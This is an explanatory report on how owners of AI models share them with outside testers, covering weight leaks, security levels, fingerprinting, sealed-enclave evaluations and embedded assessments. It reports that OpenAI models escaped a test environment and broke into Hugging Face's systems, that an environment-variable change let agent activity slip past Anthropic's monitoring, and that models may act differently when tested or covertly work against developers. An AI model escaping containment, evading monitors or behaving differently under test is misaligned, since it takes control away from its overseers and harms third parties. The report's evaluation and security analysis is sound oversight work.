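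To judge what customers will get, the tester needs the filters and hidden instructions that an owner often adds around a model, as well as the weights. The tester also has to pay for the computers to run the model, which can be expensive if it is very large.

The main drawback for the owner is that it can't take the copy back. It can ask the tester to delete the file, but it can't check whether anyone kept another copy. A thief who has the weights also needs the architecture, but RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it. The thief would need computing power too, which RAND's 2024 report estimates at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

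A stolen language model loses commercial value as better ones come out, although it keeps any dangerous abilities. A ship's controller may stay in service for many years, and someone who wanted to cause a collision could practise on a stolen copy.

Owners of leading models have usually avoided sharing weights. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat in 2023, OpenAI said it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights "remain controlled".

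### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta offered the models only to researchers it would approve case by case. These researchers received the weights and could retrain the models for any purpose.

*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing) reports that the LLaMA models leaked a week after Meta began taking requests for access. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of them on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Someone used Meta's public code page to ask the company to add the link there. Some 4chan users soon said they were running the model on their personal machines.

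Analytics India Magazine claims that the leaker left in the files a unique identifier meant to help trace leaks. It adds that the torrent was still available days later. This is a single report, and it doesn't establish that Meta identified anyone.

The leak left researchers who followed the rules worse off than those who ignored them. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the example of a Stanford team that had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. The team held back Alpaca's weights while it talked with Meta, even though anyone could already download the original LLaMA weights.

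The LLaMA case is only partly comparable to confidential testing, because Meta shared the models with a research community. An owner who deals with one tester can negotiate a contract, inspect the machines and learn the names of everyone involved.

### Mistral, 2024

The French company Mistral shared a model with far fewer outsiders and still lost control of it. The model appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name Miqu-1-70B. VentureBeat reports that users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models unannounced.

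Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Even an old model like Miqu can be worth stealing. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of users' early tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

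Mensch mentioned the watermark but didn't say that Mistral had used it to find the source. The company may not have needed it, since it had only a few customers to ask.

### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak about Anthropic's practices, and guessed where the model was.

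The contractor did evaluation work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so the case is directly relevant to outside testing. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. The group reportedly still had access when the story broke, but Anthropic could end that access by closing the route they had used. Meta had no such control over the copies of LLaMA on strangers' computers.

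A security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez guessed that thousands of people at the 40 companies had access and considered a leak nearly inevitable. If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with ten people and 63% with a thousand.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI has also put weights on a computer it doesn't own. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (January 2025) reported a deal to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

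Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet. By August, o3 was running on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer.

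OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use its models. Its terms include selective review of uses and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off some scientific projects that had been using it. The laboratory is building a separate machine for less sensitive work.

The arrangement seems to have worked well enough to continue, and Los Alamos National Laboratory reported growing use after one year of the partnership. Neither that report nor Vox's account is evidence that the weights are still secret, since a theft from a classified network might never become public. Few testers could copy the arrangement, because most lack the guards, cleared staff and isolated network that a nuclear weapons laboratory already has.

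### How far a few cases can be trusted

In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing LLaMA and Mistral. Two leaks would be far more alarming if owners had shared weights four times than if they had shared them 400 times. Nobody publishes the total, and companies have little reason to announce that they shared a model without incident.

Some thefts probably go uncounted too. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files on a public forum. A rival company or an intelligence service would keep a stolen model to itself, and the owner might never notice. An owner therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how likely a leak is, or to judge whether enthusiasts are a greater danger than spies.

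These cases help show how leaks can happen. Mistral's model leaked through someone at a customer, and the Mythos group used a contractor's access. An owner should therefore look closely at the tester's staff as well as its defences against hackers.

### Contracts and isolated machines

A contract can name the people who may use the weights, limit what they do with them, and require them to delete their copy. This gives honest testers clear rules and may make careless testers take more care. But the damages an owner can recover may be far smaller than the loss, especially if the person responsible is an employee with few assets. The contract also doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the file.

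An isolated machine leaves fewer ways to take the weights out. The tester can disconnect it from every network, lock the room, keep phones and storage devices outside, and require two people to be present. Like a limit on output, isolation works best for large models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so a thief needs a storage device or a fast connection. The weights of DNV's small wind-turbine network, however, would fit on a few sheets of paper.

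Isolation doesn't stop people from remembering what they have learned. RAND makes this point in a later report about research insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are much harder to contain than weights. A tester who studies a model's internals may learn some of them, and the owner has to rely mainly on the contract to keep those confidential.

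### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels that owners and testers can use as a common scale. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers a system can probably withstand and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs; best-effort encryption of the weights |
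| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; guarded data centres; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An interface that makes the weights hard to copy; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; enclaves; four independent layers |
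| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A tester with excellent SL2 security might therefore do little to prevent a leak like Mistral's. An owner worried about the tester's employees should ask for SL3.

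At SL3, authorised users can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A tester can still run the model privately, and perhaps retrain it or record its activations, but loses the freedom they wanted to open the file and use it in other ways. SL4 adds enclaves, so sharing weights at that level becomes more like sending an encrypted container.

The tester's security has to match the owner's, because a thief can choose which copy of the weights to steal. RAND warns that strong protection for one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The owner's own security may be weak. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

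RAND based its security levels largely on interviews with experts, not on measured leak rates. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered very useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

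RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level. Most testers will fall well short of SL5, so an owner whose model would interest a hostile state probably shouldn't share the weights at all.

### Fingerprints that mark each copy

An owner who shares several copies can mark each one, so that a leaked file points to the recipient. One simple method changes the weights very slightly, in a different secret pattern for each recipient. Suppose two laboratories receive a controller with three weights:

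| Copy | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Secret pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9000 | −0.4000 | 0.2000 | none |
| Laboratory A | 0.9001 | −0.4001 | 0.2001 | +, −, + |
| Laboratory B | 0.9001 | −0.3999 | 0.1999 | +, +, − |

To check a leaked copy, the owner subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, reverses the sign of each difference where a laboratory's pattern has a minus, and adds up the results. If the copy came from laboratory A, the total is 0.0003 with A's pattern and −0.0001 with B's.

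Retraining makes the mark harder to detect. Suppose it shifts every weight at random by about 0.01, a hundred times as much as the mark did. With N weights, the mark contributes N × 0.0001 to the total, while the random shifts mostly cancel out and contribute about √N × 0.01. For a million weights, the mark contributes 100 and the random shifts about 10, so the mark stands out. DNV's network has only 1,185 weights, so the mark contributes 0.12 and is hidden by random shifts of about 0.34. The maker of a small controller could use a larger mark, but that might affect the steering.

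This check requires the leaked weights. If a thief only offers the model as an online service, the owner needs a mark that shows up in the model's answers. The owner can train each copy to give an odd reply to a secret question. Laboratory A's copy might answer "copper" when someone asks for the colour of harbour 7316, while B's answers "violet". With a dozen such questions, a chance match is very unlikely.

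*Prompt2Fingerprint (2026)* tested how well fingerprints survive retraining. The researchers retrained ten fingerprinted versions of each of several models with three passes through general instructions or medical conversations. Nearly all the models with 3 or 7 billion weights kept their fingerprints, while smaller ones, such as one with half a billion weights, lost a few.

The result is encouraging, but even if all ten versions of a model kept their marks, the true survival rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). The retraining was also ordinary, whereas a thief who suspects a mark may try to remove it.

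Other fingerprints use traits a model already has. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models (2026)* uses the internal pattern linked to a model's refusals. In tests that included 76 modified models, the fingerprint identified the parent model with high accuracy, and it survived compression, retraining and merging with other models. It was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, and a thief who wants to misuse a model has good reason to use such attacks.

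In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found traces in the text that models write. They could still detect these traces in distilled models, and could tell apart lightly retrained versions of the same model. These natural traces can help an owner show that a suspicious model descends from its own. But if every recipient got the same model, the owner can't use them to tell who leaked it, and still needs a separate mark for each copy.

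Marking the tester's copy changes its hash, so the tester can't compare hashes to confirm that the copy matches the model customers use. The owner could let a neutral party check that the two differ only by the mark.

A mark shows which organisation received the leaked copy, but not who leaked it. Someone may have hacked the tester's computers, or the owner may have kept a duplicate of the marked file and leaked that. If the two sides expect a dispute, a neutral party could apply the marks and deliver the copies, so that only the recipient holds its version.

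Fingerprints don't prevent anyone from copying or running a model. The owner can check for one only after finding a suspicious model, which may never happen if a thief uses the copy in private. Fingerprints may still deter a tester's employees from posting a copy online, but only if the employees know about them, so the owner should tell them that every copy has a fingerprint but not reveal what it is.

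## Reports from real evaluations: sealed enclaves and testing on the owner's premises

An owner who won't hand over a model's weights can let testers send their code to the model or work on the owner's premises. Companies have tried both in recent years, mostly in short pilots that the participants themselves have described.

### Trials without real secrets, 2023 and 2024

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot at the French video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the site's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its records on a secure server, including each video's title, its tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers used mock data to write their analysis code, then sent the code to Dailymotion with an explanation. The company read the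 code and let it run on the real records, which the researchers never saw. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The software, PySyft, came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without seeing it. This version suited testers who didn't need to keep their code secret, because Dailymotion could read all of it. The company could also have refused any question it disliked.

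In 2024, OpenMined tried an enclave evaluation in which each of two parties kept a secret from the other. Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) supplied questions about biology. Both went into an enclave, which ran only code that both sides had approved and issued certificates proving that it had done so. The institute couldn't see the model's weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the questions, although it could read the code that fed them to the model. A government may have good reason to hide such questions, since a test about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information.

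In this trial, however, neither the model nor the questions were secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from the public CAMEL Biology dataset. Once everything was in the enclave, the run took under two hours, though Trask and colleagues note that it used only five rows of the dataset. GPT-2 can answer five questions in seconds, so running the model probably took up little of that time, and the figure is a poor guide to how long a full test would take.

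Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems were solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is more reserved. It reports that the trial produced useful feedback on missing security features, but that no organisation had yet trusted the system with anything it wanted to protect.

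### Testing Gemini in a sealed enclave, 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had taken that step in August 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, on a single H100 processor in Google's cloud.

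AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark produced by MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons obtained them from suppliers under strict non-disclosure terms and didn't share them widely even within its working groups. The Singaporean institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

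The technical report by Trask and colleagues, which the participating organisations wrote together, sets out the procedure:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it a single privilege over the other party, the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party checks the enclave's attestation for itself.
3. If their programs have to fit closely together, each can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to write code against.
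4. Each party uploads its real material and its code, and may hide secret passages of the code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it. Software in the enclave certifies that the hidden passages call only permitted functions.
6. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the test. It sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff judged themselves. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

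Hiding the answers from the owner helps protect the prompts, because an answer often reveals the question. But it also makes the result harder for the owner to dispute or act on. If AVERI had found 30 dangerous answers among 1,000, Google could not have checked whether it agreed about those 30, and would have needed AVERI to describe them to know what to fix. The owner also can't watch for signs of copying, so it has to write any limit on queries into the code that both sides approve.

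The technical report gives no scores, number of prompts or running time, so outsiders cannot learn from it how safely Gemini answered. The pilot is still evidence that two organisations with real secrets could agree to such a test and carry it out. The report's figure of less than 5% for the enclave's slowdown comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from a measurement in the pilot.

The pilot also fell short of the procedure in some respects. Google ran the model with some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to permitted functions. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. The enclave's operating system lacked a reproducible build because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Its source code is public, however, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation.

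These exceptions matter more because Google both owned the model and hosted the enclave. The enclave had to hide the prompts from Google, which also controlled the building and so had the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, but a tester who distrusts a model's owner would do better with a neutral host.

### Is "double-blind" the right name?

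The pilot was double-blind only in the sense that neither side could see the other's secret. In a medical trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug. AVERI's staff knew which model they were judging, and that could have influenced how they rated its answers. Beers and Toner's term, "mutual secrecy", is more accurate, as is the similar term used in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

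The name can also make the protection sound more complete than it was. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a "cryptographic wall" around the test, but the protection included software that only Google could check. Still, testers had previously relied on contracts and the owner's promise not to keep logs. The enclave made it much harder for an owner to accidentally keep the prompts and train a later model on them, which may be a more common problem than deliberate cheating.

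The Gemini pilot's claim to be first depends on the exact wording. Trask and colleagues mention that MLCommons' medical platform had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Google's enclaves. The pilot was new because it combined a company's "frontier-class" language model with another organisation's secret benchmark.

Testers have to visit a company to learn how it uses its models internally and whether its staff respond when something goes wrong, because a sealed enclave can't show them these things.

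### The Huawei precedent

Britain was inspecting a supplier's secret software long before AI companies began inviting outside testers. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telecommunications networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its inspectors held British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code. From 2014, a board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, oversaw the centre. Accountants audited its independence from Huawei every year.

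The inspectors found serious weaknesses in Huawei's engineering. According to the board's 2019 report, one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, some of them long outdated. A tester who could only send messages to the equipment would have struggled to discover this.

But the inspectors couldn't reliably match the source code they read to the software in use. That required reproducible builds, and flaws in Huawei's build process prevented these across its products. The 2019 report concluded that, until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the inspectors had examined the exact source code used to build the software in British networks. After nearly a decade of inspections, the board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

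The weights of an AI model are easier to match because nobody has to compile them. A visitor could compare a hash of the weights on the test machine with a hash of those on the machines that serve customers. This works only if the owner gives the visitor access to both, and the program that runs the weights still needs a reproducible build. The maker of a ship's controller that contains hand-written logic would face the same difficulty as Huawei.

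### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, use the term "embedded assessment" for a test that gives outsiders access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. They date the first one at a leading AI developer to March 2026. In that assessment, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves).

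The visitor found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing an environment variable (a setting a program reads from its surroundings) caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who only queried the model could not have found it, because the flaw was in the monitoring, not the model.

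The second visit followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled the records it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps.

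Even on site, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues regard both visits as useful pilots that had too few people, too little time and too narrow a scope to judge how well either company manages its risks.

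### The case for employee-level access

In September 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for much deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. The paper points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

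In other work, Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine sensitive internals and report only the conclusion, which makes a company's safety claims more credible without revealing its secrets. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than an outsider feasibly can, but argues that detecting deception takes other skills too, and that specialists who visit several companies can apply what they learn at one to the next. This may alarm a company worried about rivals, because the same specialists would also be studying its competitors' models.

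Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that the commitment is to an ongoing arrangement rather than a one-time visit. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these pledges but warned that they might have little effect if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

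OpenAI soon published its own expectations. These included time for the company to fix problems before outsiders publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that would merely embarrass the company, especially if publication must wait until after a model's release.

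### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) describes many of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
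| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analysing models' internals; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and their raw reasoning |

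METR has access to only one run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. But that access includes versions of the model saved during training, which testers of a finished model never see. If a model learned to cheat halfway through training and later learned to hide it, the saved versions might show when each change happened.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will also see the raw reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers to prevent copying. On-site access can allow this because OpenAI can show the reasoning to a few people on its own devices without exposing it to thousands of anonymous accounts.

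Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the contract. OpenAI approves each member of the visiting team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It provides the devices, workspace and computing power, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

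### Who decides what the public learns

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For example, if Transluce found that a released model deceived its user in 1% of tests and an internal model did so in 10%, it could publish only the 1% figure.

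The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an independent oversight committee. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee and say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These rights give some protection against a misleading report, but the public still can't see the evidence.

Apollo's terms are somewhat different. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publicly explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the deal.

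Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing mistaken remarks and gossip, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true.

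Charnock and colleagues recommend a stronger arrangement, in which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would state in each report whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a company withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous owner to take part, but it would also amount to a veto, and readers would see only the evaluations that companies had allowed to finish.

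### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly object that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

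Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from raising concerns about the company.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

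The assessors will see training records and unreleased models that few outsiders have seen, but Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and he calls the assessors credible, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

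Most of the work has barely begun, so there is evidence about the contracts but little about results. Apollo's four months should be over by the spring of 2027, and its reports will be a better test of whether the terms allow unwelcome findings to reach the public.

### Clean rooms and clean teams

Other industries have long let outsiders study valuable secrets on site. Companies planning to merge, for example, need to compare prices and costs before they commit, but they remain competitors if the deal fails. They therefore put the sensitive material in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space that logs every visit and prevents anyone from removing documents. Only a small group, called a clean team, may use the room. The team typically consists of outside advisers or employees with no role in the competing business, and it reports only agreed conclusions to the two companies.

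A clean team could test a ship's controller in the same way. The maker and the laboratory might choose two engineers who don't work for a rival manufacturer. The engineers would read the source code and run simulations in a locked room at the maker's office. They would tell the laboratory only that the controller ignores a second vessel under certain conditions, not how the rest of it works.

Charnock and colleagues describe similar rules elsewhere:

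- In American patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer. They can't take copies, and the owner of the code logs every inspection.
- Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office and read-only access to the bank's systems.
- A country can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets.
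- Some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have examined until a year has passed.

The clean room also needs an exit check. A dishonest visitor could hide a very small model's weights in the tables of a written report, so the owner of such a model has to check the numbers closely. The owner of a large model should worry more about descriptions of how it was made.

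Confidential information can also get out through a lawsuit, where a tester's notes may become evidence. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract require testers to warn the model's owner of any legal demand for their notes, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. The owner can also keep the detailed notes in the clean room, although this makes it harder for the tester to defend its conclusions later.

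### What the European Union can demand

The arrangements at OpenAI and Google were voluntary. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose AI models whether or not their providers agree. The Commission can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also test the most capable models to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

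The Commission can request access through an API, the interface through which programs query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and list the possible fines. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

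Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't mention model weights or visits to a company's offices. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large online platforms. Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover an enclave, or a tool that records a model's activations on the provider's machines, but a provider could dispute how far it extends. The AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, so a provider can't refuse simply because the material is confidential.

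The article is therefore most useful to a tester who wants to query a model or read its code. It gives a much weaker basis for the interviews, internal messages and unannounced observations that embedded evaluators want. It also covers only general-purpose models, so it wouldn't help a laboratory test a ship's controller.

Other rules require companies to hire testers. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to ensure that qualified outsiders evaluate their models. These rules create work for testers, but the company usually still chooses whom to invite.

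### On-site testing compared with remote querying

The clearest advantage of on-site testing is that testers can examine parts of a system that outside users can't reach. The flaw METR found at Anthropic was in a system that customers never touch, and Huawei's duplicated libraries were visible only in the source code. A visitor can also notice when staff don't do what the documents describe. But the size of the advantage depends on what the tester wants to know. The audit experiments with planted behaviours showed that a well-equipped tester can find many faults from a model's answers alone, and someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice may gain little from testing on site.

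Remote tests are quicker to start because the tester needs only an account and perhaps a contract, while a visit may also require background checks, company devices, a supervised room and staff to answer questions. Once testing begins, it can go faster on site. A remote tester who finds something odd may wait days for an explanation, but one on site can ask the engineer who built the system. On-site co-simulation also avoids the network delays that made a long search for collisions impractical. The time available varies widely for both remote and on-site tests. Outside testers have had anything from no access before a model's release to more than 20 working days, while METR had six days at OpenAI and Apollo will have four months.

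The shortage of organisations that can do this work slows it more than any single contract does. A team of six that spends four months at one company can't test another company's models during that time. Remote queries are easier to automate, so the same team could run one set of questions against a dozen companies' models in a week.

A remote tester can also be more independent. It can buy access as an ordinary customer, use its own computers and publish without asking anyone, although the owner may see its questions. An on-site tester depends on the owner for entry, equipment and further access, which gives it a reason not to displease the owner. Months in the same office may also make testers more sympathetic to their hosts. A law that guarantees access, or a contract that runs for several years whatever the findings, would reduce this dependence.

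On-site testers may also find it harder to keep their own secrets. Transluce may bring some of its tests to OpenAI, but it will run them on OpenAI's equipment. A tester that needs to hide its questions from the model's owner would do better with an enclave, even though it would learn much less about the company.

The main additional risk for the owner is that people will leak information. The owner can limit the number and length of answers from a query service, but not what a visitor remembers. One sentence about a training method that failed might save a rival months of work. Visitors may also overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the test, and employees may tell them things in conversation that they would never put in a document.

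Charnock and colleagues note that remote access often requires the owner to send access credentials over the internet, and that someone who breaks into the tester's network may steal them. This is especially dangerous if the credentials give access to a model's internals. On site, the owner can keep the credentials on its own machines and revoke a visitor's access when they leave.

Charnock and colleagues argue that visitors under a strict cooling-off rule could in some respects be a smaller risk than the company's own staff, because employees already know more secrets than any visitor will see and many can leave to join a competitor. This is plausible for one or two visitors who see only what they need, but less convincing for a permanent team with access to everything, because the team would add to the number of people who know the secrets without replacing any employees.
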